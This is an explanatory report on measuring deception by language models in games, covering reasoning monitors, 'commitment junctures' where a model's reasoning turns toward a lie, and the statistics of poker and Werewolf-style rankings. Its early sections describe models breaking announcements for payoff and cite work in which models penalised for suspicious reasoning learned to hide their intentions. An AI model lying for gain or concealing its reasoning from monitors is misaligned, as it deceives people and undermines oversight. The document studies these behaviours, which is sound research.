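Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second model can check that reasoning for signs of awareness that the first was misleading someone. In Shi's one-shot games, a judge model scored the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements from 1 to 5. A 1 meant the reasoning didn't mention the announcement, and a 5 meant it was strategic, for instance by considering that others couldn't see the model's choice. For most models, the majority of cases scored 1 or 2. Awareness had little to do with how often models broke their announcements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 nano broke theirs at almost the same rate (56.6% and 55.5%), but 26.5% of Claude's cases scored 1, compared with 81.4% of GPT-5 nano's.

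Shi concludes that in most of this behaviour the models pursue a higher payoff without reflection, so there is no deceptive reasoning for a monitor to find. A milder reading is also possible. The experimenter chose the announcements, so a model may have ignored a promise because it had never made it.

A judge also sees only what the model writes. Shi cites work by Baker and colleagues in which models penalised for suspicious reasoning during training learned to hide their intentions. *Four Bridges* collects agents' private thoughts but leaves them out of the scoring, partly because a model knows that the field is being recorded. Three judge models label only the public messages and are not shown which agent was informed or how the game ended. A fixed program then combines each judge's labels with the facts of the game to classify the run. The three classifications agreed in 346 of 392 runs.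 On a sample of 24 runs, three human annotators agreed with the final category 85% of the time on average. Answers to narrow questions about messages are easier to check than a broad judgement about what a model had in mind.

### Where reasoning commits to a lie

Merrill and Srivastava studied reasoning without relying on a judge's interpretation. They used four open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. For each game position, they sampled responses until they had one chain of reasoning that ended in an honest play and one that ended in a lie. They cut the reasoning after a chosen sentence, had the model continue it 50 times, and used the exact label to count how many continuations ended in a lie.

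Suppose that 15 of the 50 continuations end in a lie if the reasoning is cut after sentence 20, and 35 if it is cut after sentence 21. Sentence 21 then raises the estimated chance of a lie from 30% to 70%. Merrill and Srivastava call a sentence a "commitment juncture" if it raises this chance by more than 30 percentage points. With 50 continuations per cut, the standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the true value) is at most about 7 points for each estimate and 10 for the difference between two, so a juncture is a jump of at least three standard errors. To save computing time, Merrill and Srivastava tested only about 15 cuts in each chain of reasoning, concentrated where the chance of a lie changed most.

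In Cheat, between 26% and 44% of the chains that ended in a lie contained a juncture, depending on the model. On average, the first juncture came between 55% and 73% of the way through the chain. In most of the deceptive chains, the method found no single sentence that turned the model toward lying. The lie may have been likely from the start or become likely gradually.

The junctures that did appear often made sense to human readers. A majority of crowd workers predicted a deceptive action in 26% of cases when the extract stopped just before the juncture, and in 79% when it included the juncture. But the wording can be quite innocent, as in a juncture in Cheat that begins "Putting it all together, I think the best course of action is". Classifiers that used only the words were close to useless at finding junctures in a setting they hadn't trained on, scoring between 0.47 and 0.54 on a scale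 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Classifiers based on the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words it draws on, scored between 0.64 and 0.73, which is better than chance but too low to give reliable warnings.

Merrill and Srivastava also tried to prevent the lies. Using Cheat alone, they picked out between 0.8% and 8.3% of the attention heads, the components that carry out this mechanism. They replaced the activity of these heads during the juncture sentence with activity from an honest continuation. This reduced the sentence's per-token likelihood (a token is a word or part of a word) by 46% to 75% in Cheat and by 31% to 77% in the four other settings, which included used-car sales and investment advice. When they nudged the same heads in one model as it wrote, the share of deceptive outcomes fell only from 63% to 52%, but they applied the nudge to just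 the first 50 tokens.

The transfer between settings suggests that the lies in Cheat share some internal mechanisms with deception in tasks that look quite different. It doesn't show how often the models lie, because the dataset contains equal numbers of honest and deceptive chains by design. A juncture also doesn't prove that a model intended to mislead. If a model misread an eight as a five halfway through its reasoning, the chance of a false claim would jump at that sentence too. Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that their labels track actions, not intent. The problem is worst in their maze game, where a guide counts as deceptive if it recommends anything but a shortest route, even by mistake.

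## How much does a win rate depend on the opponents?

Dewey and colleagues' Liar's Poker program, Solly, learned by playing billions of hands against itself, and its strategy stayed fixed after training. In a given situation, it picks among the possible bids with the same probabilities, whoever the opponent is and whatever happened in earlier hands. Any difference in its win rate between opponents must therefore come from the opponents or luck. In the two-player game with three digits each, Solly won 60% of its hands against GPT-4.1 but only 44% against a program the researchers trained to beat it.

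| Opponent | Hands | Solly's win rate | Units won per 100 hands (standard error) | Share of Solly's final bids that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,000 | 60% | +19 (3) | 65% |
| o3 | 1,000 | 55% | +9 (3) | 65% |
| Elite human players | 100 | 48% | −4 (10) | 50% |
| Program trained to beat Solly | 1,000 | 44% | −12 (3) | 38% |

A final bid is one that the opponent challenges and the bidder lets stand, which ends the hand. The figures in the last column are approximate and derived from Dewey and colleagues' breakdown of how each side won its hands.

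With 1,000 hands, the standard error of the win rate is about 1.6 percentage points. The 16-point gap between GPT-4.1 and the trained program is about seven times the standard error of the difference, so luck can't explain it. The result against humans is much less certain. Five veteran traders played 20 hands each, so the standard error is five points. Solly may be slightly better than the traders, or it may do as badly against them as against the trained program. It did better against humans in two other formats, one with five digits each and one with three players, but 100 hands were too few to show that it was ahead in either.

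The language models lost partly because of how they handled bids. Both estimated how many matching digits to expect, bid on that estimate the same way every time, and generally assumed that nobody was bluffing. GPT-4.1 was vague about the probabilities and never used the rebid. Solly made the final bid in about three-quarters of their hands. The o3 model calculated expected values and competed harder for the last bid, and 53% of its wins came from bidding, compared with 34% for GPT-4.1. Dewey and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found no attempt to track the opponent's habits.

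The same way of bidding can lose against one set of opponents and win against another. Solly was 9 units ahead of o3 in the two-player game. But when it played two copies of o3 at once in a preliminary test, Solly lost 3 units per 100 hands, the copy seated just before it won 15, and the other copy lost 12. The winning copy acted straight after the other copy, whose bids were a reliable guide to the digits it held.

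Dewey and colleagues later tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for 200 hands each. Unaided, all of them trailed Solly, although 200 hands leave a standard error of about 7 units per 100 hands. Most of them did better when the prompt included the probabilities Solly would have used in their position, and some then beat Solly.

### One strong opponent for every model

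Scores are easier to compare if every model faces the same opponent. In March 2026, Provost and colleagues had each language model they tested play 5,000 hands of two-player hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program from a commercial poker-training site. ("GTO" stands for "game-theory optimal", poker players' term for equilibrium play.) The program approximates an equilibrium and computes its strategy during the hand instead of looking it up. It had already beaten Slumbot, which won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2018, by 19.4 bb/100 over 150,000 hands. A method called AIVAT removed much of the luck from the scores.

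| Agent | Score in bb/100 (standard error) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −16.0 (3.0) |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −17.8 (3.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 (4.4) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 (2.3) |
| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 (6.4) |
| Grok 4 | −60.0 (7.7) |
| *Always folds* | −64.6 (1.7) |
| GPT-4o | −64.9 (7.6) |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | −107.9 (9.1) |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 (13.1) |
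| *Always checks or calls* | −241.1 (13.4) |
| *Acts at random* | −284.9 (15.1) |
| *Always goes all-in* | −380.6 (2.2) |

The agents in italics each follow a simple script. The one that always folds would lose 75 bb/100 if its opponent never folded first, because it loses half a big blind per hand from one seat and a whole one from the other. Its actual loss is smaller because GTO Wizard AI sometimes folds first.

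GPT-4o did no better than this agent, which folds every hand. A more detailed listing in the same paper puts GPT-4o at −60.9, which is still well within the error. GPT-4o played its hands, but its calls, bets and bluffs together earned no more than folding would have. GPT-4 would have lost about 72 bb/100 less by folding every hand. An evaluator who used these scores to measure skill at misleading opponents would have to rate GPT-4o level with an agent that never bets.

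Even the agents' ranking depends on the opponent. The all-in agent has the worst score in the table, but it would win 75 bb/100 from the always-fold agent, which would give up its blind on every hand. GTO Wizard AI wins slightly less against the always-fold agent because it plays to be safe against any opponent and doesn't adjust to one that always folds.

This also makes it a poor test of bluffing. In Kuhn poker, a player who never bluffs and one who always does can both break even against an equilibrium opponent, because that opponent doesn't change how often it calls. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adjust either, so a model that bluffs far too often or too rarely may lose little or nothing by it.

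Value errors, such as calling a large bet with a hand that is nearly always beaten, lower the score. Provost and colleagues suspect that the language models are highly exploitable because they mix their actions so little, but a benchmark with an opponent that doesn't adapt can't measure how much they would lose because of it.

Li and colleagues tested later models against the same program in April and May 2026. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 bb/100 (standard error 2.5) and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 17.0 (2.8). The researchers then added their library of expert rules. At each decision, ordinary code classifies the hand, the shared cards and the betting so far, retrieves the advice for that situation, and narrows the legal actions to a few reasonable ones for the model to choose from. The losses fell to 5.7 bb/100 (2.1) for GPT-5.5 and 8.7 (6.4) for Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 4.6's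 loss fell from 20.4 to 8.0 (2.9).

Another agent used the rules without a language model and always took the first action on the list. It lost 13.2 bb/100 (1.9), the same as GPT-5.5 with an ordinary prompt. The tie is weak evidence of how the two would compare against other opponents. The rule-based agent is fully predictable, so an opponent who learned its rules could probably win far more from it, whereas GPT-5.5 might be able to change its play in response. Neither trait affects the result against an opponent that never adapts.

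### Averages and ratings from many opponents

The alternative is to have the models play one another. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the poker test on Google DeepMind and Kaggle's platform, in which ten models met in all 45 pairs for 20,000 hands per pair. Each model could see the full history of up to 100 hands against its current opponent, and the harness revealed both players' cards after every hand, even when someone had folded. The models were instructed to play the equilibrium by default and to depart from it to exploit an opponent's habits. A model that bluffs predictably can therefore lose chips if its opponents notice.

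A model's score is its average result over all its opponents, so it depends on who else entered. The ten scores add up to zero because one model's gains are another's losses. Suppose model B wins 5 bb/100 from each of its nine opponents, while model A loses 5 to B, breaks even with seven others and wins 90 from a very weak tenth entrant. A's average is 9.4 and B's is 5, so A ranks above B even though B beats every other model. Without the weak entrant, B would rank above A.

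Averages are also unfair if some models have met stronger opponents than others. Rating systems correct for this by estimating everyone's strength together. In the Elo system, which came from chess, the expected chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their ratings *R*:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

In the closely related Bradley–Terry model, each player has a strength *s*, and A beats B with probability *s*_A / (*s*_A + *s*_B). Setting *R* to 400 × log₁₀ *s* turns this into the Elo formula. The traditional Elo method adjusts two ratings after each game, so the order of the games matters, while a Bradley–Terry fit finds the strengths that best fit all the results at once. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use a Bradley–Terry fit for chess and set the lowest-rated model to zero, since only differences between ratings are meaningful. For example, Gemini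 3 Pro's rating of 1325 and o3's rating of 1009 give Gemini an expected score of 86% against o3.

In a bluffing game, Elo ratings can wrongly predict who will beat whom. Solly's 60% win rate against GPT-4.1 is odds of 1.5 to 1, and 400 × log₁₀ 1.5 is about 70, so Solly rates about 70 Elo points above GPT-4.1. The same calculation puts the program trained to beat Solly 42 points above Solly, and so 112 points above GPT-4.1, which implies that it would beat GPT-4.1 about 66% of the time. But it might do much worse, or even lose, because it learned only to exploit Solly's habits, and GPT-4.1 has different ones.

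TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers developed for online video games, extends this approach to teams and to games with more than two players. It stores an estimate of each player's skill and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. The estimate moves more after a surprising result, and more for a newcomer than for a player with a long record. Leaderboards often rank players cautiously, by the estimate minus three times the uncertainty. Each player still has only one skill level, so TrueSkill can't represent a player who is strong against one type of opponent and weak against another.

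Ratings for betting games also depend on whether they count wins or chips. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), in *GENSTRAT*, had twelve language models play more than 40,000 matches of 50 newly generated two-player betting games. They adapted the Bradley–Terry method to predict the margin in chips instead of the chance of winning. On this scale GPT-6 Astra scored +0.72 and Llama 3.3 70B scored −2.56, so the expected gap between their winnings in one game is 3.28 chips. When Shadarevian and colleagues fitted the same matches by wins alone, the order of the models changed somewhat, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two lists (1 would mean identical orders). Neither order is wrong, because a model can win many small pots and lose a few large ones, but the models were instructed to maximise chips.

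### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

A single rating per player works only if the players can be put in order. In rock-paper-scissors they can't, and bluffing games can produce the same kind of cycle. Take three fixed strategies for Kuhn poker, the three-card game with a one-chip bet. All three bet every king, never bet a queen, always call with a king and never call with a jack. They differ only in two habits:

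- The **nit** never bluffs with a jack and never calls with a queen.
- The **bluffer** always bets a jack when it can but never calls with a queen.
- The **caller** never bluffs but always calls with a queen.

The bluffer wins an average of 1/4 of a chip per hand from the nit, over both seats and all six deals, because the nit folds queens too often. The caller wins 1/12 from the bluffer, because it calls the bluffs with queens. The nit wins 1/6 from the caller, because the nit never bluffs and the caller loses to kings when it calls with queens.

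Any of these strategies can finish first in a round-robin tournament. The table gives the average chips per hand for one copy of each strategy.

| Entrants | Nit | Bluffer | Caller |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | −0.042 | **+0.083** | −0.042 |
| One nit, one bluffer, three callers | **+0.063** | 0 | −0.021 |
| One nit, five bluffers, one caller | −0.181 | +0.028 | **+0.042** |

The strategies are the same in every row. An organiser who enters several similar models, such as different sizes from the same family, can unintentionally change the winner in this way. Correcting for opponents' strength doesn't solve the problem, because the nit's result depends on whether its opponents bluff or call too much, which a single strength figure doesn't measure.

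Shadarevian and colleagues found little sign of this among language models. In 41 of the 47 pairs of models that met, the higher-rated model also won the head-to-head match, and none of the six exceptions was statistically significant. But their design made cycles less likely. Each match was a single deal, and the models had no memory of earlier deals and no information about their opponents, so they had little chance to exploit one another's habits. In a separate test against fixed programs, telling the models their opponent's strategy gained them about 0.7 chips per game. The models can evidently exploit an opponent's weaknesses once they know about them, and longer matches with a shared history would give them more opportunity to do so.

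### Equilibrium ratings

One response to cycles and duplicate entries is to stop averaging results over whichever models happened to enter. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) treat evaluation as a game in which two players each choose a model and a third chooses a question to test them on. They find an equilibrium, which is a mixture of such choices. A model's rating is how much the first player would gain or lose by always picking that model while the others keep to the equilibrium.

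The three Kuhn strategies need no test questions, so a game between them has only two players. Its equilibrium is a mixture of one-sixth nit, one-third bluffer and one-half caller. Each strategy breaks even against an opponent drawn from this mixture, so all three have a rating of zero. This seems fair, since each strategy beats one of the others and loses to the other. If two more callers enter, the callers together still make up half of the mixture, and the ratings stay the same. An entrant that lost to the mixture on average would have a negative rating.

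Liu and colleagues also simulated what happens when developers keep adding models designed to top a leaderboard. Under Elo ratings, which reflect average performance, the new models increasingly specialised in whichever skill was most common in the initial test questions, but they stayed more varied under equilibrium ratings.

Calculating such a rating is harder when the evaluation game has more than two players or isn't zero-sum, because there may be many equilibria that give different ratings. A common solution is to choose the most evenly spread mixture, but this brings back the problem of duplicates. An even spread over models A and B gives each a half share, but adding two more copies of B raises B's total share to three-quarters. Liu and colleagues therefore devised a measure of spread that counts identical options as one.

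Game Arena's public Werewolf leaderboard, which Kelly announced, ranks models by an equilibrium rating. The raw win rate is a particularly poor guide in this game, because a model can win often by drawing the easier role or having good teammates. The four roles in this version are werewolf, ordinary villager, and two villagers with special powers, the Seer and the Doctor. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use about 31,000 games to estimate how well each model does in each role. They then calculate ratings from a separate game in which the players choose models and roles, much as Liu and colleagues' players choose models and test questions. They also divide each model's overall rating into contributions from the four roles.

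Equilibrium ratings also have drawbacks. A 100-point Elo difference means the higher-rated player has a 64% chance of winning, while an equilibrium rating has no such simple interpretation. When one model beats all the others in a two-player contest, the equilibrium consists of that model alone, and every other model's rating depends only on its games against that model. Games among the weaker models then have no effect, even though they may be the best evidence about those models. Adding copies of existing entrants doesn't change the ratings, but a new model with a different style can still change the equilibrium and everyone's rating.

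### A fixed panel

An evaluator can also keep the other players the same across tests instead of correcting for differences between them. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, did this with Mini-Mafia, a simplified variant of Werewolf with four players: a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. On the first night, the mafioso kills one villager and the detective learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors exchange messages for two rounds and then vote on whom to arrest. The mafioso and the detective usually accuse each other, and the remaining villager must decide which to believe.

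Costa and Vicente scored a model as mafioso by having it play 100 games with each of five panel models, which took both of the other roles. The table gives the number of wins for three of the ten models they tested.

| Mafioso | vs DeepSeek V3.1 | vs GPT-4.1 Mini | vs GPT-5 Mini | vs Grok 3 Mini | vs Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 23 | 57 | 43 | 15 | 48 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 14 | 47 | 49 | 8 | 59 |
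| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 20 | 30 | 1 | 35 |

With the same prompt and role, Claude Opus 4.1's win rate ranges from 15% to 57% depending on its opponents. A report that gave only one of these figures could make the model look very bad at deception or good at it. The ranking of models may also change with the opponents. Claude Opus 4.1 did better than Grok 3 Mini against three panel models but worse against GPT-5 Mini and Mistral 7B. Those two reversals, of 6 and 11 points, could be luck, because with 100 games each, the standard error of a difference is up to 7 points.

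Costa and Vicente put the results on a common scale by comparing the ten models' win rates against the same panel member. From each model's win rate, they subtract the average of the ten and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the ten are spread. On this scale, Claude Opus 4.1's 15 wins against Grok 3 Mini are about 0.9 standard deviations above average and its 57 wins against GPT-4.1 Mini about 1.2, so the two results are similar despite the large difference in wins. A model's final score is the average of its scaled results against the five panel members.

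They also fitted a formula to all the games, with one number for each model in each role:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *v* × (*m* − *d*)

Here *p* is the mafioso's chance of winning, *m* the mafioso's skill at deceiving, *d* the detective's skill at passing on the truth, and *v* the villager's sensitivity to the difference. If *m* exceeds *d* by 1, the mafioso wins 73% of the time when *v* is 1 and 88% when *v* is 2. When *v* is 0, the villager guesses at random, so even an excellent liar wins only half the time. This may be why every mafioso's results against Mistral 7B, a weak villager, lie between 35 and 59 wins. When Costa and Vicente used the formula to predict win rates for combinations of models left out of the fit, the typical error was about 8.5 percentage points, part of which is random variation from playing only 100 games.

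The formula rules out cycles by design, because every villager with a positive *v* would rank the mafiosos in the same order. It is also less accurate when the mafioso is much stronger than the detective.

A fixed panel of five opponents makes results comparable over time, because new models can play the same opponents later. But if the opponents are all weak, or share a blind spot, a high score shows only that a model can fool those five. The final scale is also relative to the ten models in the comparison, so replacing a weak model with a strong one would lower the other models' scores. The panel doesn't control for the prompt either. When Costa and Vicente cut their prompt from about 800 words to 12, the new deception scores correlated with the old ones at only about 0.5.

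### Scripted players and trained opponents

A scripted player never changes and takes little compute to run, so it can serve as a fixed baseline. The always-fold agent made the GTO Wizard scores interpretable in this way. On the poker ladder run by the company Softmax, two scripted players compete with entrants that each consist of a language model and a prompt. In Kuhn poker, one of the scripts follows an exact equilibrium strategy, betting one-sixth of its jacks and half of its kings when it acts first. An entrant that loses to it over many hands must be making value errors. Breaking even with it doesn't show good bluffing, for the same reason that results against a near-equilibrium opponent don't show it in hold'em. Simple scripts can also reveal whether a model adapts. For example, a good player should soon stop bluffing against a script that always calls.

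To search for a particular agent's weak points, an evaluator can freeze the agent's strategy and train a new program to win as much as possible from it. Neither a panel nor a script does this. Dewey and colleagues tested Solly this way, using a standard learning method and about a million moves of practice for each opponent. In the three-player game, they trained a separate opponent for each seat, with copies of Solly in the other two. Against an early version of Solly, these opponents won about 1 unit per hand, half of the maximum of 2. Against later versions they won only about 0.25, so Solly had become harder to exploit as it learned.

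Such a result is a lower bound on exploitability. In the two-player game, the trained program won 12 units per 100 hands from Solly (with a standard error of 3), so Solly can lose at about that rate. Solly might lose faster to a better strategy that the program didn't find. Dewey and colleagues also trained a program with layers four times as large, and it won no more. The size of the program is therefore less likely to have been the limit, but a different learning method might still find a weakness that both programs missed.

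Cost is the main obstacle to training a program to beat a language model. Solly chooses a move almost instantly, so a program can play millions of practice hands against it at little cost. GPT-5.5 cost Li and colleagues about $0.30 per hand, so 100,000 hands would cost about $30,000. A language model that remembers earlier hands may also change its play during training, leaving the program no fixed strategy to learn against. Dewey and colleagues expect that adaptable human players would easily beat the language models in a multi-player game, because they would notice how much the models' bids reveal. A few skilled people might therefore find a model's weaknesses in far fewer hands than a program that starts from nothing, although their winnings would also be only a lower bound on how much the model could lose.

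## How many games does a reliable comparison need?

An agent can beat a well-chosen opponent in a short match through luck alone. Its true win rate is the share of games it would win if the match went on forever. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured win rate and the true one:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the measured win rate and *n* is the number of games. The formula assumes that the games are independent, which may not be true of games in the same session. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors above and below the measured rate. If evaluators repeated the whole match many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true win rate. The table shows the results for an agent that wins 60% of its games.

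| Wins | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 15.5 points | 30% to 90% |
| 60 of 100 | 4.9 points | 50.4% to 69.6% |
| 600 of 1,000 | 1.5 points | 57% to 63% |

After ten games, the agent could be much better than its opponent or much worse. After 100, it is probably better, but the confidence interval for its win rate only just excludes 50%. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so halving it takes four times as many games. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends publishing the standard error and the number of questions with every test score, and the same advice suits game results.

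The formula fails in very short matches. If an agent wins ten games out of ten, the calculated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though ten wins can't prove that the agent would always win. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this kind of interval for fewer than a few hundred data points. It also found that bootstrapping, which estimates the error by redrawing the observed results at random, does poorly on small samples. The Wilson interval is a better choice. It includes every true win rate that would put the observed result within 1.96 standard errors. For ten wins out of ten, it runs from 72% to 100%.

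### Small advantages take many games to detect

Suppose agents A and B play each other, and A's true win rate is 55%. The evaluator declares a difference only if the result is statistically significant, which usually means that two equal players would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed less than 5% of the time. The test's power is the chance that it detects A's advantage, and 80% is a common target.

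If *s* is the standard error, A's measured win rate has to be at least 1.96*s* above 50% to be significant. Since A's true rate is 55%, its measured rate will be above 55% − 0.84*s* in 80% of matches. To get 80% power, the evaluator needs enough games for these two points to meet:

50% + 1.96*s* = 55% − 0.84*s*

This makes *s* just under 1.8 percentage points. For win rates near 50%, *s* is about 50/√*n* points, so the match needs about 785 games. If A's true win rate is 52%, it needs about 4,900.

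A 100-game match would detect A's 55% win rate only about one time in six. The result would be significant only if A won at least 60 games, so any match that did detect the advantage would make it look at least twice as large as it is. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, cites work by Card and colleagues showing that many standard language test sets are also too small to detect the improvements that papers report on them. Billings and Kan, in *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions*, expected the problem to get worse as poker programs improved, because the best programs would be closer in skill.

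Evaluators need even more games if A and B each play a third agent instead of each other, because the evaluator then compares two measured win rates, both affected by luck, rather than one measured rate with a fixed 50%. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which is about 1.4 times the error of either rate if the two errors are equal. To tell 55% from 50%, each agent must play about 1,570 games, or 3,140 in total. To tell 52% from 50%, each needs about 9,800. If both agents play the same deals, some of their luck is shared and cancels out in the difference, so fewer games are enough.

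Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap can also be misleading. If the standard errors are equal, the intervals overlap until the win rates are 3.9 standard errors apart, but a difference of 2.8 standard errors is already significant.

### Why poker takes more

Poker results are noisier because a single hand can win or lose from half a big blind to a whole stack. Players usually state this spread as a standard deviation per 100 hands. For no-limit hold'em, OddsReference, a site for poker players, puts it at 60 to 100 big blinds, and the *Poker Variance Calculator* on PokerGods, another such site, puts it at 80 to 120.

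Data from real games support these figures. Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015), in *Beyond Chance?*, analysed online poker records with 456 million entries, one for each player in each hand. They picked out the best and worst 1% of players from one six-month period and simulated contests between the two groups, using hands they played in the next six months. The better group won 21.2 bb/100 more on average, but the better player was still behind 29% of the time after 1,000 hands and 4% after 10,000. Both percentages imply a standard deviation of about 86 big blinds per 100 hands.

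Results vary more in two-player poker because each player is involved in every hand. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2018) report in *AIVAT* that the poker program DeepStack beat a group of professionals by 49 bb/100 over 44,852 hands, with a 95% interval of ±22. That implies a standard deviation of nearly 240 bb/100. The table shows how many hands it takes to detect a true win rate above zero with 80% power.

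| True win rate | Hands needed, standard deviation 100 | Hands needed, standard deviation 240 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 bb/100 | 314,000 | 1.8 million |
| 20 bb/100 | 20,000 | 113,000 |
| 50 bb/100 | 3,100 | 18,000 |

The first row is roughly the win rate of a strong professional. Provost and colleagues had each language model play 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI. Over that many hands, the standard error of a result not corrected for luck would be about 34 bb/100. In raw chips, GPT-5.4 won by 29 bb/100 and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21, but after the correction they had lost by about 18 and 20.

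### PokerBattle

In the 2025 PokerBattle tournament, nine language models played no-limit hold'em with play money for five days. They played 3,799 hands with blinds of $10 and $20, according to tbreak. OpenAI's o3 made the largest profit, and TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* credits it with "the most consistent game". The table converts four of the results into big blinds, assuming each of these models played all 3,799 hands.

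| Model | Result | bb/100 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | +$36,691 | +48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +$33,641 | +44 |
| Grok | +$28,796 | +38 |
| Kimi K2 | −$13,970 | −18 |

The gap between o3 and Claude was $3,050, or about 153 big blinds (4 bb/100). With a standard deviation of 100 bb/100, the standard error is 100/√37.99, or about 16 bb/100, for each result and about 23 bb/100 for the difference. Two equally good players would finish at least this far apart about 86% of the time. To detect a true gap of 4 bb/100 with 80% power, each model would have to play nearly a million hands, which would take about three and a half years at the tournament's pace.

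A standard deviation of 100 may be too low for this event. Van der Hoeven's *LLMs Sit Down at the Poker Table* describes a hand in which o3 held two aces and Gemini put in 500 big blinds ($10,000) with two queens. That is more than three times the final gap between o3 and Claude, so the order of the top two could have depended on one hand.

The tournament gives some evidence that o3 could win at that table, since o3's result is about three standard errors above zero. But the table included Llama 4, which played far too many hands and lost its entire $100,000. The top three models made a combined profit of $99,128, and van der Hoeven reports that the other models tried to play more hands against Llama. A model's profit therefore depended partly on how much of Llama's money it happened to win.

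The poker player Victoria Livschitz, whose analysis van der Hoeven summarises, considers 3,800 hands too few for firm conclusions about poker skill but enough to identify patterns of play. This is reasonable, because habits are easier to measure than profits. Llama chose to put money in before the shared cards were dealt on more than 60% of its hands, and even 1,000 hands would measure that rate with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Livschitz also found that the models rarely bluffed deliberately, and that many apparent bluffs came from misreading their cards. That finding relies on the models' recorded reasoning, and it is better evidence about deception than the order of finish.

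### Claudico

Long matches can also be inconclusive. In 2015, Carnegie Mellon University's program Claudico played 80,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against four of the world's best players, 20,000 against each. *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015) reports that the professionals finished $732,713 ahead in play money. With a big blind of $100, that is 9.2 big blinds per 100 hands. Professionals consider such a margin huge, but Burch and colleagues describe the result as "only on the edge of statistical significance".

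With a standard deviation of 240, the standard error would be about 8.5 bb/100, and the result would not have been close to significant. But the organisers had already removed some of the luck. According to Wikipedia's article on Claudico, two professionals played at the same time with the cards reversed, so that one received the cards Claudico held against the other.

Individually, Bjorn Li won about 26 bb/100, Doug Polk won 11, Dong Kim won 4, and Jason Les lost 4. Ranking the four players by these results would be even less reliable than comparing the whole team with Claudico, because each played only a quarter of the hands.

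The match also shows the danger of checking for significance before the end. After 42,100 hands, the professionals led by 626,892 chips, and The Robot Report wrote that a lead of around 600,000 would be significant. They had won 14.9 bb/100 up to that point, but won only 2.8 bb/100 over the remaining hands. If the organisers had been free to stop as soon as the lead became significant, they could have announced a clear human victory.

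An evaluator who tests at the 5% level halfway through and again at the end has about an 8% chance of finding a false difference between equal players, and more checks raise that chance. To avoid this, the evaluator can fix the number of games in advance or use a sequential test, which sets a stricter threshold to account for repeated checks. The Carnegie Mellon team planned 120,000 hands for their next match, in 2017 (Fortune, 2017). Other things being equal, 50% more hands reduce the standard error by only 18%.

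### The leader is partly the luckiest

Suppose ten equally good models each play 100 games against the same opponent, and all have a true win rate of 50%. The standard error of each measured win rate is 5 percentage points, so on average the highest of the ten will be about 58% and the lowest about 42%. A reader who sees only the top score, with its usual confidence interval, will overestimate that model, because the evaluator selected it for its high score.

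*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calls this the winner's curse, a term from the study of auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. The effect also distorts the rest of the table, where scores near the top tend to be too high and those near the bottom too low.

Data from Potter van Loon and colleagues show how large the effect can be in poker. The researchers ranked 36,570 players who had each played at least 1,000 hands in six months. The top tenth won 33 bb/100 in that period but only 5 in the next six months, while the bottom tenth lost 36 and then only 6. These averages weight each hand equally. The top group stayed ahead, so the first ranking reflected some skill, but most of the group's apparent advantage disappeared.

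PokerBattle probably exaggerated o3's advantage in the same way. If the eight models other than Llama had been equally good and had split Llama's losses evenly, each would have won about 16 bb/100 on average. With a standard error of 16, the luckiest of the eight would have won around 40 on average, not far below o3's 48.

One correction is to have the leader play new games and report only those results, since luck in the first set doesn't carry over. Another is to rank players by their winnings divided by the standard error, which gives less credit for a high average over a few hands. When Potter van Loon and colleagues ranked players this way, the top tenth's winnings fell only from 10 to 6 big blinds per 100 hands in the next period.

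*SOTA or Luck?* proposes a correction that needs no new games. The evaluator resamples the results many times, ranks the models each time and counts how often each model takes each place. The resamples also give each model an adjusted score and a range of plausible ranks, which the evaluator can use to group models into tiers. Putting o3 and Claude in the same tier would describe the PokerBattle results better than naming a winner.

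### Many comparisons produce false differences

Vals AI's poker test included 17 models, which form 136 pairs. If all 17 were equally good and an evaluator tested every pair at the 5% level, about seven pairs would show a significant difference by chance.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 136 pairs, a difference must be about 3.6 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96, and keeping 80% power takes about 2.5 times as many games. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It applies the Bonferroni threshold to the strongest result, then divides the 5% by 135 for the next, by 134 for the one after, and so on until a result fails. Both methods limit the chance of even one false claim. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false claims among the differences an evaluator reports, which may be enough for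 an exploratory study.

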